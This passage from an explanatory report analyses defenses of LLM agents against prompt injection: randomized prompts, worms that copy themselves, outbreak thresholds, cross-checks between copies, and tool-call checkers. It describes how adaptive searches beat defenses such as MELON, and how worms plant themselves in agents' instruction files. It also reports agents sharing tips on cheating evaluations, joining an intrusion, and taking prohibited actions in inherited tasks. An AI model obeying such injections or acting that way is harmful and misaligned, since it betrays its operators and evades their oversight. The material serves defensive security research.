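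MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense, because some of the injections it found happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon found injections with an exception for summarizing, and success rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points. Randomly rewording the hidden request would probably not have helped, because the exception applied to summarizing in general.

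In this table, the first figure in each cell is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack and the second is the rate for the adaptive search:

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 0%, 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 23%, 95% |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 0%, 84% |

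Spotlighting substantially reduced the success of adaptive attacks only on GPT-5 Mini, and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to succeed there too. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 tries without a defense and 14 with spotlighting.

AgentDojo's spotlighting uses fixed marks, so these results don't directly test random ones. But Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the prompt-based defenses. One successful text presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. That argument doesn't depend on the marks, so it would presumably work with random ones too.

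None of the 12 defenses draws a system prompt or persona from a pool. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that optimizes attacks over a pool of random prompts or separators and compares the result with the best fixed prompt or separator. The evidence from image classifiers and these 12 defenses suggests that the benefit of randomization would be much smaller in such a test than in the static tests.

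### Limits, alarms and fresh secrets

Defenders can reply that real attackers don't get 800 tries with full feedback. A limit on tries works well when the success rate per try is already low. To keep the overall chance of success below 10%, the company could allow 105 tries at 0.1% each or ten tries at 1% each. At 37% per try, a single try would exceed the 10% limit.

Randomization makes such a limit more effective by making the attacker's search noisier. If the screener used one fixed prompt and no random sampling, a single try would show whether a text works. When a text succeeds on about 37% of random draws, the attacker needs roughly 90 tries to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. Gao and colleagues agree that random defenses hinder attackers who have few queries and know little about the transformations. They add that an attacker may still infer the transformations unless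 the set of possible transformations changes over time. For prompts, this would mean regularly replacing the pool as well as redrawing from it.

Limits work only against attackers who have to practice on the company's own system and can't easily open new accounts. The base model is usually available to any customer, so an attacker can practice elsewhere by writing their own recruiter, auditor and clerk prompts, optimize a text against all of them, and send the company only the final version.

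Alarms have the same gap, but they can be effective against people who search on the live system. If a detector catches each failed attempt with a probability of 20%, and its misses are independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a 96% chance of setting it off at least once. The misses are no longer independent if the attacker finds wording that the detector always misses, as many of the attacks on the four detectors did. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 honest CVs a day creates 100 cases to review.

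Using a fresh secret for every request protects against the attacker Dorzhiev and Liu describe, who extracts a separator from one reply and reuses it in a later request. Guessing is also impractical if the secret is long. If it is five random characters from a set of 30, as Hines and colleagues suggest, 10,000 guesses have only a 0.04% chance of including a match. But if it is drawn from a pool of 84 separators, an attacker who always guesses the same one has a 70% chance of at least one match in 100 requests. Neither kind of secret protects against text that works regardless of the separator.

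Drawing a new persona for every request also gives persistent attackers new chances. The company could instead use a secret key to assign each applicant one persona, so that they couldn't keep resubmitting a CV until they drew a favorable one. But this would give applicants time to study the persona they had. The better option depends on whether the company is more worried about repeated attempts or about leaks.

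Defenders have the greatest advantage when an injection is planted in a document, because the attacker may never see what the agent did. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares attackers with different amounts of information, giving each ten tries in each of 30 scenarios. An attacker who saw only the agent's replies had to judge from the wording whether the injection had worked, since each reply looked like an ordinary answer. By contrast, participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and the software showed them whether each attack had succeeded.

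A job applicant who submits one CV and receives a rejection weeks later cannot use the screener to search for an injection that works or to learn its current prompt. But attackers can find out that some injections worked, for example when the agent sends them an email or opens a link on their site. An applicant can also practice in advance on the same base model. Their chance of success then depends on how often an injection tuned on system prompts they wrote themselves also works on the company's prompt. No one has measured that rate for different system prompts on one base model.

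## Does variation limit how far an attack spreads, and can it expose one?

Operators of large fleets also need to know how many agents one attack can compromise. Suppose 1,000 agents read the same poisoned web page, and its injection has a 10% chance of working on any given system prompt. For simplicity, assume the injection works on either all or none of the agents that share a prompt.

If all 1,000 agents share one prompt, the attack has a 0.10 chance of compromising all of them, so it compromises 100 on average. If the operator instead splits them into ten groups of 100, each with its own prompt and the same 0.10 chance of being compromised, the average is still 100. But if the groups' failures are independent, the chance that at least one group is compromised rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

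| Agents compromised | One shared prompt | Ten independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| At least 100 | 10% | 65% |
| At least 300 | 10% | 7% |
| At least 500 | 10% | 0.2% |
| All 1,000 | 10% | one in ten billion |

Splitting the fleet helps when harm grows faster than the number of compromised agents. For example, a company's staff might be able to cover for 200 missing agents but not for 1,000. If harm grows with the square of the number compromised, average harm is proportional to the square of the mean number plus the variance. That sum is 100² + 300², or 100,000, for the shared prompt and about 100² + 95², or 19,000, for the ten groups, a drop of 81%.

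Splitting the fleet increases the risk when an attacker needs to compromise only one agent. If every agent can open the same customer database, splitting the fleet into ten groups raises the chance of theft from 10% to 65%.

Both effects shrink if the groups tend to fail together. If a share ρ of payloads work on either all ten prompts or none, and the rest work on each prompt independently, the correlation between any two groups' failures is ρ.

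| Correlation ρ | At least one group falls | All groups fall | Average squared loss, relative to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | almost never | 19% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 9% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The lower rows are probably more realistic for strong attacks on agents with the same base model, because a single role-play text worked on many custom GPTs.

These figures assume that each agent keeps the same prompt. If every agent instead drew one of the ten independent prompts for each request and read the page ten times, the Nag Factor would raise the average number of agents compromised at least once from 100 to about 490.

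### Injections that copy themselves

Some injections also get a compromised agent to pass them on to other agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this lateral movement and treats it as one of seven stages of an attack.

The early demonstrations of attacks spreading between agents used models that are now old. The Morris II worm spread through email assistants that look up stored messages before they reply. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes how a malicious email entered an assistant's database, and the assistant later retrieved it and wrote a reply containing private data. The reply carried the attack into the recipient's database, where it could start again. Prompt Infection spread through messages that language models sent each other directly, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). *Agent Smith* (2024) simulated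 agents that chat in random pairs and pass on a malicious image.

More recent experiments used realistic software. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a three-stage worm to attack OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active instances.

1. A message persuades the agent to write the worm into a file of standing instructions, which the framework loads into the system prompt at every start.
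2. At the next start, the agent carries out the worm's commands, such as collecting information about its computer.
3. The agent includes the worm in its messages to other agents.

All three stages succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on isolated copies of the framework. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Retrying helped the worm here too, raising its success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three.

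In all of another 90 trials, the worm was still in the file after five restarts. If an operator draws a new persona but loads the same file, the worm comes back. Redrawing the prompt removes the worm only if the software rebuilds the whole prompt from a clean copy.

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found self-replicating prompt injections that worked on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In the simplest case, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an injection in an email got the assistant to quote the entire email in its reply, which passed the injection on. Other injections copied themselves into files or Slack messages. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls and is training future models to resist these attacks.

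Agents may also pick up unsafe behavior from each other without an outside attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two incidents in which OpenAI agents used message boards that no one had authorized. One board, linked to an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, had about 1,200 participants, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that in the other incident, agents turned a German wiki into a board where they shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. It is unclear how the agents found the boards. Some could have had the same idea independently, so some of the shared behavior may not have spread from one agent to another.

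### The epidemic threshold

A self-replicating attack dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. Wu and colleagues write this average as

R₀ = dq,

where d is the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts before it recovers or someone cleans it, and q is the chance that each contact succeeds. Below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − R₀) agents on average. Above 1, it can keep growing until it runs short of vulnerable agents.

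If a share s of the fleet is fully resistant and agents meet at random, the average falls to dq(1 − s). The outbreak then dies out if

s > 1 − 1/(dq).

With five contacts and the worm's 63% success rate, R₀ is 3.15, so at least 68% of agents would have to be resistant. Zhang and colleagues estimate 2.0 to 4.2 new infections in each cycle of interactions, depending on the model, so 50% to 76% would have to be resistant. But an infected agent may stay infected for many cycles. If operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, the researchers estimate an R₀ of 21 to 32, which would raise the required share to 95–97%. Their projection assumes that every agent has five peers and a default configuration, and they expect slower spread in practice.

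Varied prompts could supply some of the resistant agents. In the ten-group example, suppose each infected agent contacts five others and the payload succeeds 63% of the time on the prompts it works on at all. The payload must then work on at least four of the ten prompts to keep R₀ above 1. If it has an independent 10% chance of working on each prompt, the chance that it works on four or more is 1.3%. In a fleet with one prompt, the chance that R₀ exceeds 1 is 10%. Variety can therefore make a large outbreak less likely, even though it makes a first infection more likely.

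Much of this benefit disappears under less favorable assumptions. If half of all payloads have the same effect on all ten prompts, the chance of a large outbreak is 5.6%. If infected agents stay infected long enough to make 100 contacts each, one vulnerable group is enough to sustain an outbreak, although it can't spread beyond that group's 100 agents.

The pattern of contacts also matters. For mixed fleets, Wu and colleagues replace dq with a matrix that gives, for each type of infected agent, how many agents of every type it infects, and they use the matrix's largest eigenvalue in place of R₀.

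For example, suppose a payload succeeds 60% of the time on recruiters and 10% of the time on auditors, and each infected agent contacts four others. In an evenly mixed fleet where agents meet at random, each infected agent infects an average of 4 × 0.35, or 1.4, others (R₀ = 1.4). If agents contact only others with the same persona, R₀ is 2.4 among recruiters and 0.4 among auditors, so the outbreak grows faster among recruiters but dies out among auditors. A company that uses both personas should therefore avoid clusters of identical agents. Using only auditors would be safer still, but the company would have to know in advance that they were the safer persona.

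### Why a message from another agent may work better

An agent's resistance to direct requests is a poor guide to q. Dorzhiev and Liu cite a test by Lupinacci and colleagues in which direct injections compromised 94.4% of 18 models, and every model that had resisted was compromised when the payload came from a peer agent. These figures imply that only one model had resisted, so the comparison is weak evidence about models in general.

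Wu and colleagues provide better evidence. They wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action, such as an improper refund or a breach of medical privacy. Some agents received a direct request for the action. Others inherited an unfinished task in which another model had already investigated the case and was about to take the prohibited step, and the only new instruction was to continue. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model carried out the action:

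| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An operator who tested GLM-5.3 with direct requests would set q at 0.20 and calculate an R₀ of 1 for five contacts. Using the figure for inherited tasks would give an R₀ of 2.75. However, each scenario ran only once per condition, and the experiment covered a single handoff, so it doesn't show that the recipients would have passed the behavior on.

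The form of the handoff also mattered. When the researchers cut the inherited history short, GLM-5.3-Flash took the prohibited action in six of the 22 cases where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the other 38. Removing unfinished tool calls from handoffs might protect agents more than changing their personas, though the researchers tested neither as a defense.

### Random personas and mixed models

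In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a fleet with random personas. They simulated chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory except their files. One file held the agent's personality and instructions, and the software inserted it into the system prompt. An automated search developed payloads that got agents to perform an action and store the payload in that file. The actions ranged from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to running an install script from an unknown source.

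The researchers then changed the target agents' starting instructions. In one condition, each target had a personality drawn at random from five, including a pirate and a Zen master. The personalities didn't protect the targets. One pirate agent installed the program, stored the payload and promised to pass it on, while writing in pirate dialect.

In another condition, the agents kept the default instructions, followed by a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas. The warning made them almost completely immune, even when the search developed new payloads against it. Many of the warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the payload from its file.

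The attacks carried over even though the search had not tuned its payloads to any of the five personalities. An attacker who knew the pool could presumably do at least as well. Five is a small pool, and prompts that differed more might protect more agents. But the warning worked without any variation between prompts, much like the Safety Monitor persona that Hu and colleagues tested.

Vulnerability varied far more between models than between personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a payload in its own instructions, it deleted the payload and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

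The models ranked differently in a separate test, where an infected agent tried to spread an ideology of AI supremacy to five other coding agents. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 resisted, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 didn't. A model's resistance to one payload therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to another, and such differences make a mixed fleet useful. But Sonnet 4.6 resisted in both tests, so on this evidence a fleet of only Sonnet 4.6 agents would do better than a mixed one.

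Variation may also damage a payload as it spreads. When agents retold an ideology in their own words, they often merged it with their existing instructions, and little of the original was left after several handoffs. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect more of this drift in a more varied population. An attacker could avoid much of it by instructing agents to copy the payload exactly.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their worm averaged 3.0 handoffs, out of a maximum of five, when each agent had to write out the text again. The average was 4.1 when agents shared a link to a web page and 4.8 when they recommended an infected add-on.

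None of these experiments shows how easily such attacks spread in real deployments. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but no evidence of a very successful one. In their own copy of such a network, ordinary payloads failed to spread, partly because agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages.

### Detection by disagreement

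An operator can also use differently prompted copies to detect attacks, as N-variant systems did with differently built servers. The CV screener could work as follows.

1. The software gives the same CV to two copies of the agent with different system prompts.
2. Each copy proposes a decision, which the software doesn't carry out yet.
3. If the decisions match, the software accepts them. If they differ, a person reviews the CV.

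If an attack succeeds against the two copies with probabilities a and b, independently, both fall with probability ab and no alarm sounds. They disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). With the invented success rates from the earlier screener example, the results are:

| Attack | Copies | Both fall | Disagree | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the recruiter | Two recruiters | 81% | 18% | 1% |
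| Tuned to the recruiter | Recruiter and auditor | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Universal, works 60% of the time | Recruiter and auditor | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Universal, always works | Recruiter and auditor | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Using different prompts helps a lot against the tuned attack, which gets past two recruiters 81% of the time but past the mixed pair only 9% of the time. It doesn't help against the universal attacks. Two recruiters would also disagree 48% of the time on the 60% attack, because the model's sampling is random. If an attack always works on both prompts, the copies make the same wrong decision, so there is no disagreement to detect.

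Disagreements over honest CVs limit the method's usefulness. If the recruiter and the auditor differ on 5% of honest CVs, 10,000 CVs a day produce 500 false alarms. Ten CVs with the tuned attack would add about eight real alarms, so more than 98% of the reviews would be wasted. To reduce false alarms, the company could compare only the final decision to hire or reject, since small differences in scores are common and harmless. Agents that take many steps are harder to compare, because the copies see different results once their actions diverge. The software would have to give every copy the same history and compare one proposed action at a time.

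MELON, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, instead checks for agreement between two runs with different tasks. It detects an injection that works regardless of the task, which would go unnoticed in a comparison between a recruiter persona and an auditor persona that share a task.

JailGuard, another detector, makes several altered copies of the user's input and treats large differences between the replies as a sign of attack. It relies on attacks being more fragile than ordinary requests. If each altered copy of an attack still works with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed result from N copies is

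1 − sᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ.

If an attack has an independent probability s of surviving the alterations in each copy, the chance that it succeeds on some of eight copies and fails on others is 83% when s is 0.2 and 34% when s is 0.95. That chance falls to zero for an attack that survives every alteration.

All of these methods need extra model runs. Running two copies roughly doubles the compute for each request, and running eight multiplies it by about eight. Checking a random 5% of requests with a second copy would add only about 5% and could still reveal a campaign. If an attacker sends the recruiter attack in 200 CVs, about ten will get a second reading, and at least one disagreement is almost certain. The operator would learn of the campaign, but the attack would already have succeeded with many of the other 190 CVs.

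For self-replicating attacks, the comparison has to include messages and file changes as well as commands. Zhang and colleagues blocked all of the worm's commands, but 70% of the agents still passed the worm on.

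## What does a varied fleet cost, and how does it compare with other defenses?

Choosing a prompt at random doesn't require a second model run, but it can multiply the operator's bill. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and the operator loses that discount when a random change comes near the start of the prompt.

### Prompt caching

Before a model can answer, it has to compute an internal state for every token in the prompt. With prompt caching, the provider stores that state so that later requests can reuse it up to the first point where their text differs. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache reads tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. If a new persona is placed at the top of the system prompt, only the cached state for the tool definitions can be reused.

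Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache, and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. A cache entry lasts five minutes, and each use renews it for free.

Suppose the CV screener handles 10,000 CVs a day at a steady pace, or one every 8.6 seconds. Each request contains 6,000 tokens of fixed instructions and scoring examples, a 200-token persona and a 1,500-token CV. The input then costs:

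| Arrangement | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| One fixed persona, cached | $72 |
| New persona for each CV, placed first, no caching | $308 |
| The same, with caching left on | $370 |
| New persona for each CV, placed after the fixed instructions | $80 |

Putting the random persona first adds about $236 a day, or $86,000 a year. Leaving caching on raises the cost further, because the company pays to store text that no later request will match. Anthropic warns about the same mistake with timestamps. If the software puts the persona after the fixed instructions and ends the cached part just before it, randomizing adds less than $8 a day. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model on the list, the first two rows would be about $2 and $8, so the persona's position has little effect on cost.

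If the pool is small, the prompt for every persona can also be cached. With 64 personas, each comes up about once every nine minutes, by which time a five-minute cache entry has often expired. Anthropic offers one-hour entries, which cost $8 per million tokens to write. With those, the screener would cost about $73 a day wherever the persona appears in the prompt.

Random separators already come late in the prompt because they surround the CV. But polymorphic prompt assembling also adds a sentence to the system prompt that identifies the separators, and the operator would have to move that sentence to the end of the fixed text.

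Drawing a new persona for every request costs more when an agent takes many steps, because each request repeats the whole history. A new persona at the top of the request also prevents caching. For an agent that takes 50 steps, starting with 10,000 tokens and adding 2,000 at each step, the input on Opus 5.5 costs about $1.11 with caching and $11.80 without it. Drawing one persona per session avoids this extra cost but gives an attacker longer to study each persona.

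OpenAI has similar rates. On GPT-5.6 and later models, a standard cache write costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and a read costs a tenth or a twentieth of it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's Responses API places top-level instructions after the conversation, so an operator can change the instructions on every request without losing the cached text before them, but pays full price for the instructions each time.

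### Effects on the quality of the work

Changing a prompt's format can change how well a model performs. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that differences in spacing, separators and capitalization alone moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that the effect depends on the prompt's length.

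Eliav generated facts about a fictional universe, presented them as Markdown, plain lines, prose or a table, and asked the models to recall them. Recall was nearly perfect in every format up to at least 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats. No format was best for every model, and the more elaborate formats used 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text.

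The screener's 7,700-token prompts are well below the length at which these differences appeared, but the prompts of an agent with a long history may reach it. If one of four formats scores 48 points below the best, drawing evenly from the four lowers the average score by at least 12 points compared with always using the best.

In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. With 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt and the user's message affected four of the five models at least as much as changing the rules' format did. The move helped two models and hurt two. An operator who moves the random text to reduce caching costs should therefore test the new arrangement.

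Personas can be costly even in short prompts. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as data scientist, and wrote matching versions without the role. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as an exact number of sentences. A program checked whether each answer met all of them, and a language model scored its expertise. Adding the role changed the results by these amounts, in percentage points of each scale:

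| Model | Met all constraints | Depth of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29 | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30 | +1 |

Compliance fell most for constraints on an answer's content and less for those on its outer structure. A screener with a persona might therefore return a correctly formatted score but break a rule about what the explanation must contain.

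Ji and colleagues compared each persona with no persona, so their results don't show how much personas differ from one another. A company that always uses one persona would probably face much the same drawback as one that draws from a pool. Rewording the system prompt without assigning a role might avoid that drawback. In the study, the roles also appeared in users' messages, and a role in the system prompt could have a different effect.

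Persona length also involves a trade-off. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, long expert personas lowered knowledge test scores by 5.3 points and minimal ones lowered them by 3.6, but the Safety Monitor worked better when it was long. Expert personas also raised information extraction scores by 0.65 points out of 10 and lowered coding scores by the same amount, so a pool of personas that suits one kind of agent may not suit another.

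For the CV screener, even small differences between personas matter. If the auditor persona scores more harshly than the recruiter, two applicants with equally good CVs may get different results because different personas happened to score them. The company would have to measure that difference on honest CVs and correct for it.

### Testing and logging

Every prompt in the pool needs its own safety tests. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The company would need 300 trials without a failure to show that one prompt fails less than 1% of the time, and 19,200 in total to show this for all 64 prompts.

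Testing the pool as a whole takes fewer trials than testing each prompt separately, but it can miss a weak prompt. Suppose one of the 64 prompts fails 20% of the time and the others never fail. The pool's failure rate is then 0.3%, and 300 trials with randomly drawn prompts have a 39% chance of producing no failures. An attacker who knows the pool could design an attack for the weak prompt and repeat it until that prompt was drawn.

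The number of configurations also multiplies when several things vary. With 64 personas, four formats and three orders of the prompt's parts, there are 768 configurations, which would need 230,400 trials. The company could test personas, formats and orders separately, but only if they don't affect one another.

The model runs are fairly cheap. At the earlier prices, the input for 19,200 trials would cost about $150. Adaptive testing takes more work because someone has to search for new attacks against each prompt. If each search took up to 800 tries, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, 64 prompts would take up to 51,200 tries per scenario. The company would also have to repeat the tests whenever the provider updated the model.

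Failures are also harder to investigate. If a developer reruns a failed request with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 64, it takes 64 reruns on average to get the same prompt again. The software should therefore log the exact prompt, or the template version and random seed, along with the model version and sampling settings. Even then, the developer may have to run the request several times to reproduce the failure, because the model's own sampling is random.

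Such a log contains the secrets the defense depends on. Old single-use separators don't help an attacker, but if an agent keeps the same persona for months, anyone who can read the log can prepare an attack tailored to that persona.

### Rotating the infrastructure

Operators can also use a moving-target defense without changing the prompt. *ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly destroys and recreates the pods in which AI software runs. Kubernetes, a common tool for managing servers, groups running programs into these small units. Each new pod starts from a clean copy of the software and has a new network address. An intruder in the old pod loses anything stored in its memory and any credentials valid only there.

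Rotation protects against attackers who want to stay on a server, and it doesn't affect the quality of the agent's answers. But the new pod runs the same model with the same prompt, so an injection in a CV works as well as before. A worm in an agent's instruction file also survives if the file is on permanent storage, which ADA leaves unchanged by default. Random prompts and rotation therefore address different attacks, and neither makes up for the other's weaknesses.

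Sheriff and colleagues propose ways to measure the system's benefits but report no measurements. They acknowledge that an intruder may steal data before the next rotation. Rapid rotation can also destroy the evidence of an attack, so the same intruder can break into one new pod after another unnoticed. They recommend keeping permanent audit records. An operator who randomizes prompts similarly needs a log of which prompts were drawn.

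### One tested prompt or several varied ones

Before paying for variety, an operator should check how much protection one good prompt provides. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared several kinds of defense on the same four benchmarks. AgentDojo plants injections in tool results, and the part of ASB they used also plants them in the agent's memory. AgentLAB spreads each attack over many steps, while MCPTox hides attacks in the descriptions of tools. These are some of the results for Qwen3-max, where the first column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack and the others give attack success rates:

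| Defense | Tasks completed | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentLAB | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 21% | 40% | 76% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request | 64% | 10% | 36% | 72% | 34% |
| Spotlighting | 70% | 11% | 38% | 74% | 36% |
| SecInfer | 59% | 3% | 19% | 50% | 17% |
| CaMeL | 43% | 0% | 10% | 35% | 12% |
| ToolFence | 64% | 0% | 4% | 29% | 6% |

The two fixed prompt defenses cut attack success on AgentDojo by about half and added little overhead, but they made almost no difference on the other benchmarks. A prompt that warns against one specific threat can work much better, as the warning about self-spreading ideas did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. However, a fixed prompt doesn't guarantee protection, and adaptive attacks defeated the first two defenses in earlier tests.

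*SecInfer* (2025) is the entry closest to random prompts. It generates several answers to the same request under different system prompts and picks the one that best fits the user's task. Li and colleagues used five answers per request. SecInfer clearly did better than the fixed prompts, but its advantage may come from choosing among the answers rather than from varying the prompts. Generating five answers under one good prompt and choosing among those would show which matters.

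SecInfer also needs about five times as many model runs, and it completed fewer ordinary tasks. All of its answers depend on the same poisoned text, so an injection that works under most of the prompts can still succeed. An operator who draws only one random prompt per request avoids the extra runs but has no other answers to choose from.

### Training the model

Another option is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. StruQ and its successor SecAlign do this by fine-tuning the model on examples of injections. Li and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time without a defense, 3.4% with StruQ and 1.5% with SecAlign. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 60% without a defense to 50% with StruQ and 48% with SecAlign. Both defenses later failed against adaptive attacks.

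*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) traces part of the weakness to the training examples. In a typical example, the correct answer is "True" and the injection asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. The model can learn to reject such an obviously misplaced answer without learning to resist a subtler one. LocalAlign therefore trains on injections that lead to an answer such as "False", which is wrong but looks normal. The CV screener faces the same problem, because an injection that changes a score from 4 to 9 produces a score that also looks normal.

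In a test on research papers, prepared attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, and 7% of the time against LocalAlign. Attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded 56% and 9% of the time, respectively. LocalAlign lost less than 2% on general tests of ability relative to Meta-SecAlign. However, Gong and colleagues tested only models with four and eight billion parameters, and operators who rent a model usually can't retrain it.

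No one appears to have tested whether random prompts help a model trained in this way. They might stop an attack tuned to one exact prompt, but they could weaken the defense if the new wrappers differed too much from the training format. The operator would therefore have to keep that format fixed and vary only the wording around it.

### Using different base models

Running a fleet on several base models protects against attacks that exploit one model's particular weaknesses, though the evidence for this benefit is mostly indirect. In the forecasting study, errors were somewhat more independent when agents ran on different models, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability varied more between models than between personas.

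Mixing models has many of the same drawbacks as mixing prompts. Each model needs its own tests, and a protective prompt that works well for one may not work well for another. The models can't share cached text, and an attacker may be able to target the weakest one. For short prompts, input tokens also cost 40 times as much on Claude Opus 5.5 as on Claude Haiku 5.5.

If one model is clearly more resistant than the others, using it everywhere may be safer than mixing models, although repeated attempts can still defeat it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Random prompts could add some variety among agents that share a model, but probably less than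 a second model would.

### Limits outside the model

The strongest results come from systems that assume an injection may succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterward. In CaMeL, one model plans the task using only the user's request, and a second model reads the outside text but can't call tools. A separate program carries out the plan and tracks where every piece of data came from. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in tests by its designers, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.8 times as many input tokens.

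ToolFence, published in 2026, keeps the agent's usual way of working.

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions.
2. The list also restricts sensitive details, such as who may receive a payment.
3. When the agent proposes an action, an ordinary program compares it with the list and blocks it if it doesn't match.
4. If a legitimate step is missing from the list, an isolated model can review it and add it.

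Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company, and an injection substitutes another recipient. The agent would call the right tool with the right amount, so a simple list of allowed tools wouldn't stop the payment. ToolFence blocks it because the recipient is wrong.

ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, and the completion of ordinary tasks fell by only two points. Its runtime overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL. But 29% of the long attacks in AgentLAB still succeeded against it. These benchmark attacks were prepared in advance, whereas an attacker who knew the system might target the reviewing model in the fourth step.

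Narisetty and colleagues tested a similar system, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so a stronger search for attacks might still succeed.

The rules don't have to be secret, so random prompts can't make them stricter. At most, random prompts might reduce how often the agent proposes a forbidden action. *PACE* (2026), another system that checks tool calls, can be combined with trained defenses, which also reduce forbidden proposals. Random identifiers have a clearer role, since they stopped forged buttons on web pages in tests by Choi and colleagues. A program that checks where data came from could miss such a forgery if the attacker controls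 part of a page the agent is allowed to use.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) identifies two gaps in these systems. They assume that tools work as described, and CaMeL and Progent don't protect the agent's judgment. The second gap is serious for the CV screener. The company can easily forbid the screener to send emails or open other applicants' files, but it has to let the screener record scores. It can't use rules about permitted actions to distinguish a 9 based on the applicant's qualifications from a 9 produced by a hidden instruction.

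Random prompts could help with such a score only if the instruction failed under some of them. The company could also have a person read the highest-scoring CVs before inviting anyone to an interview. This would catch many false 9s, whichever prompt produced them.
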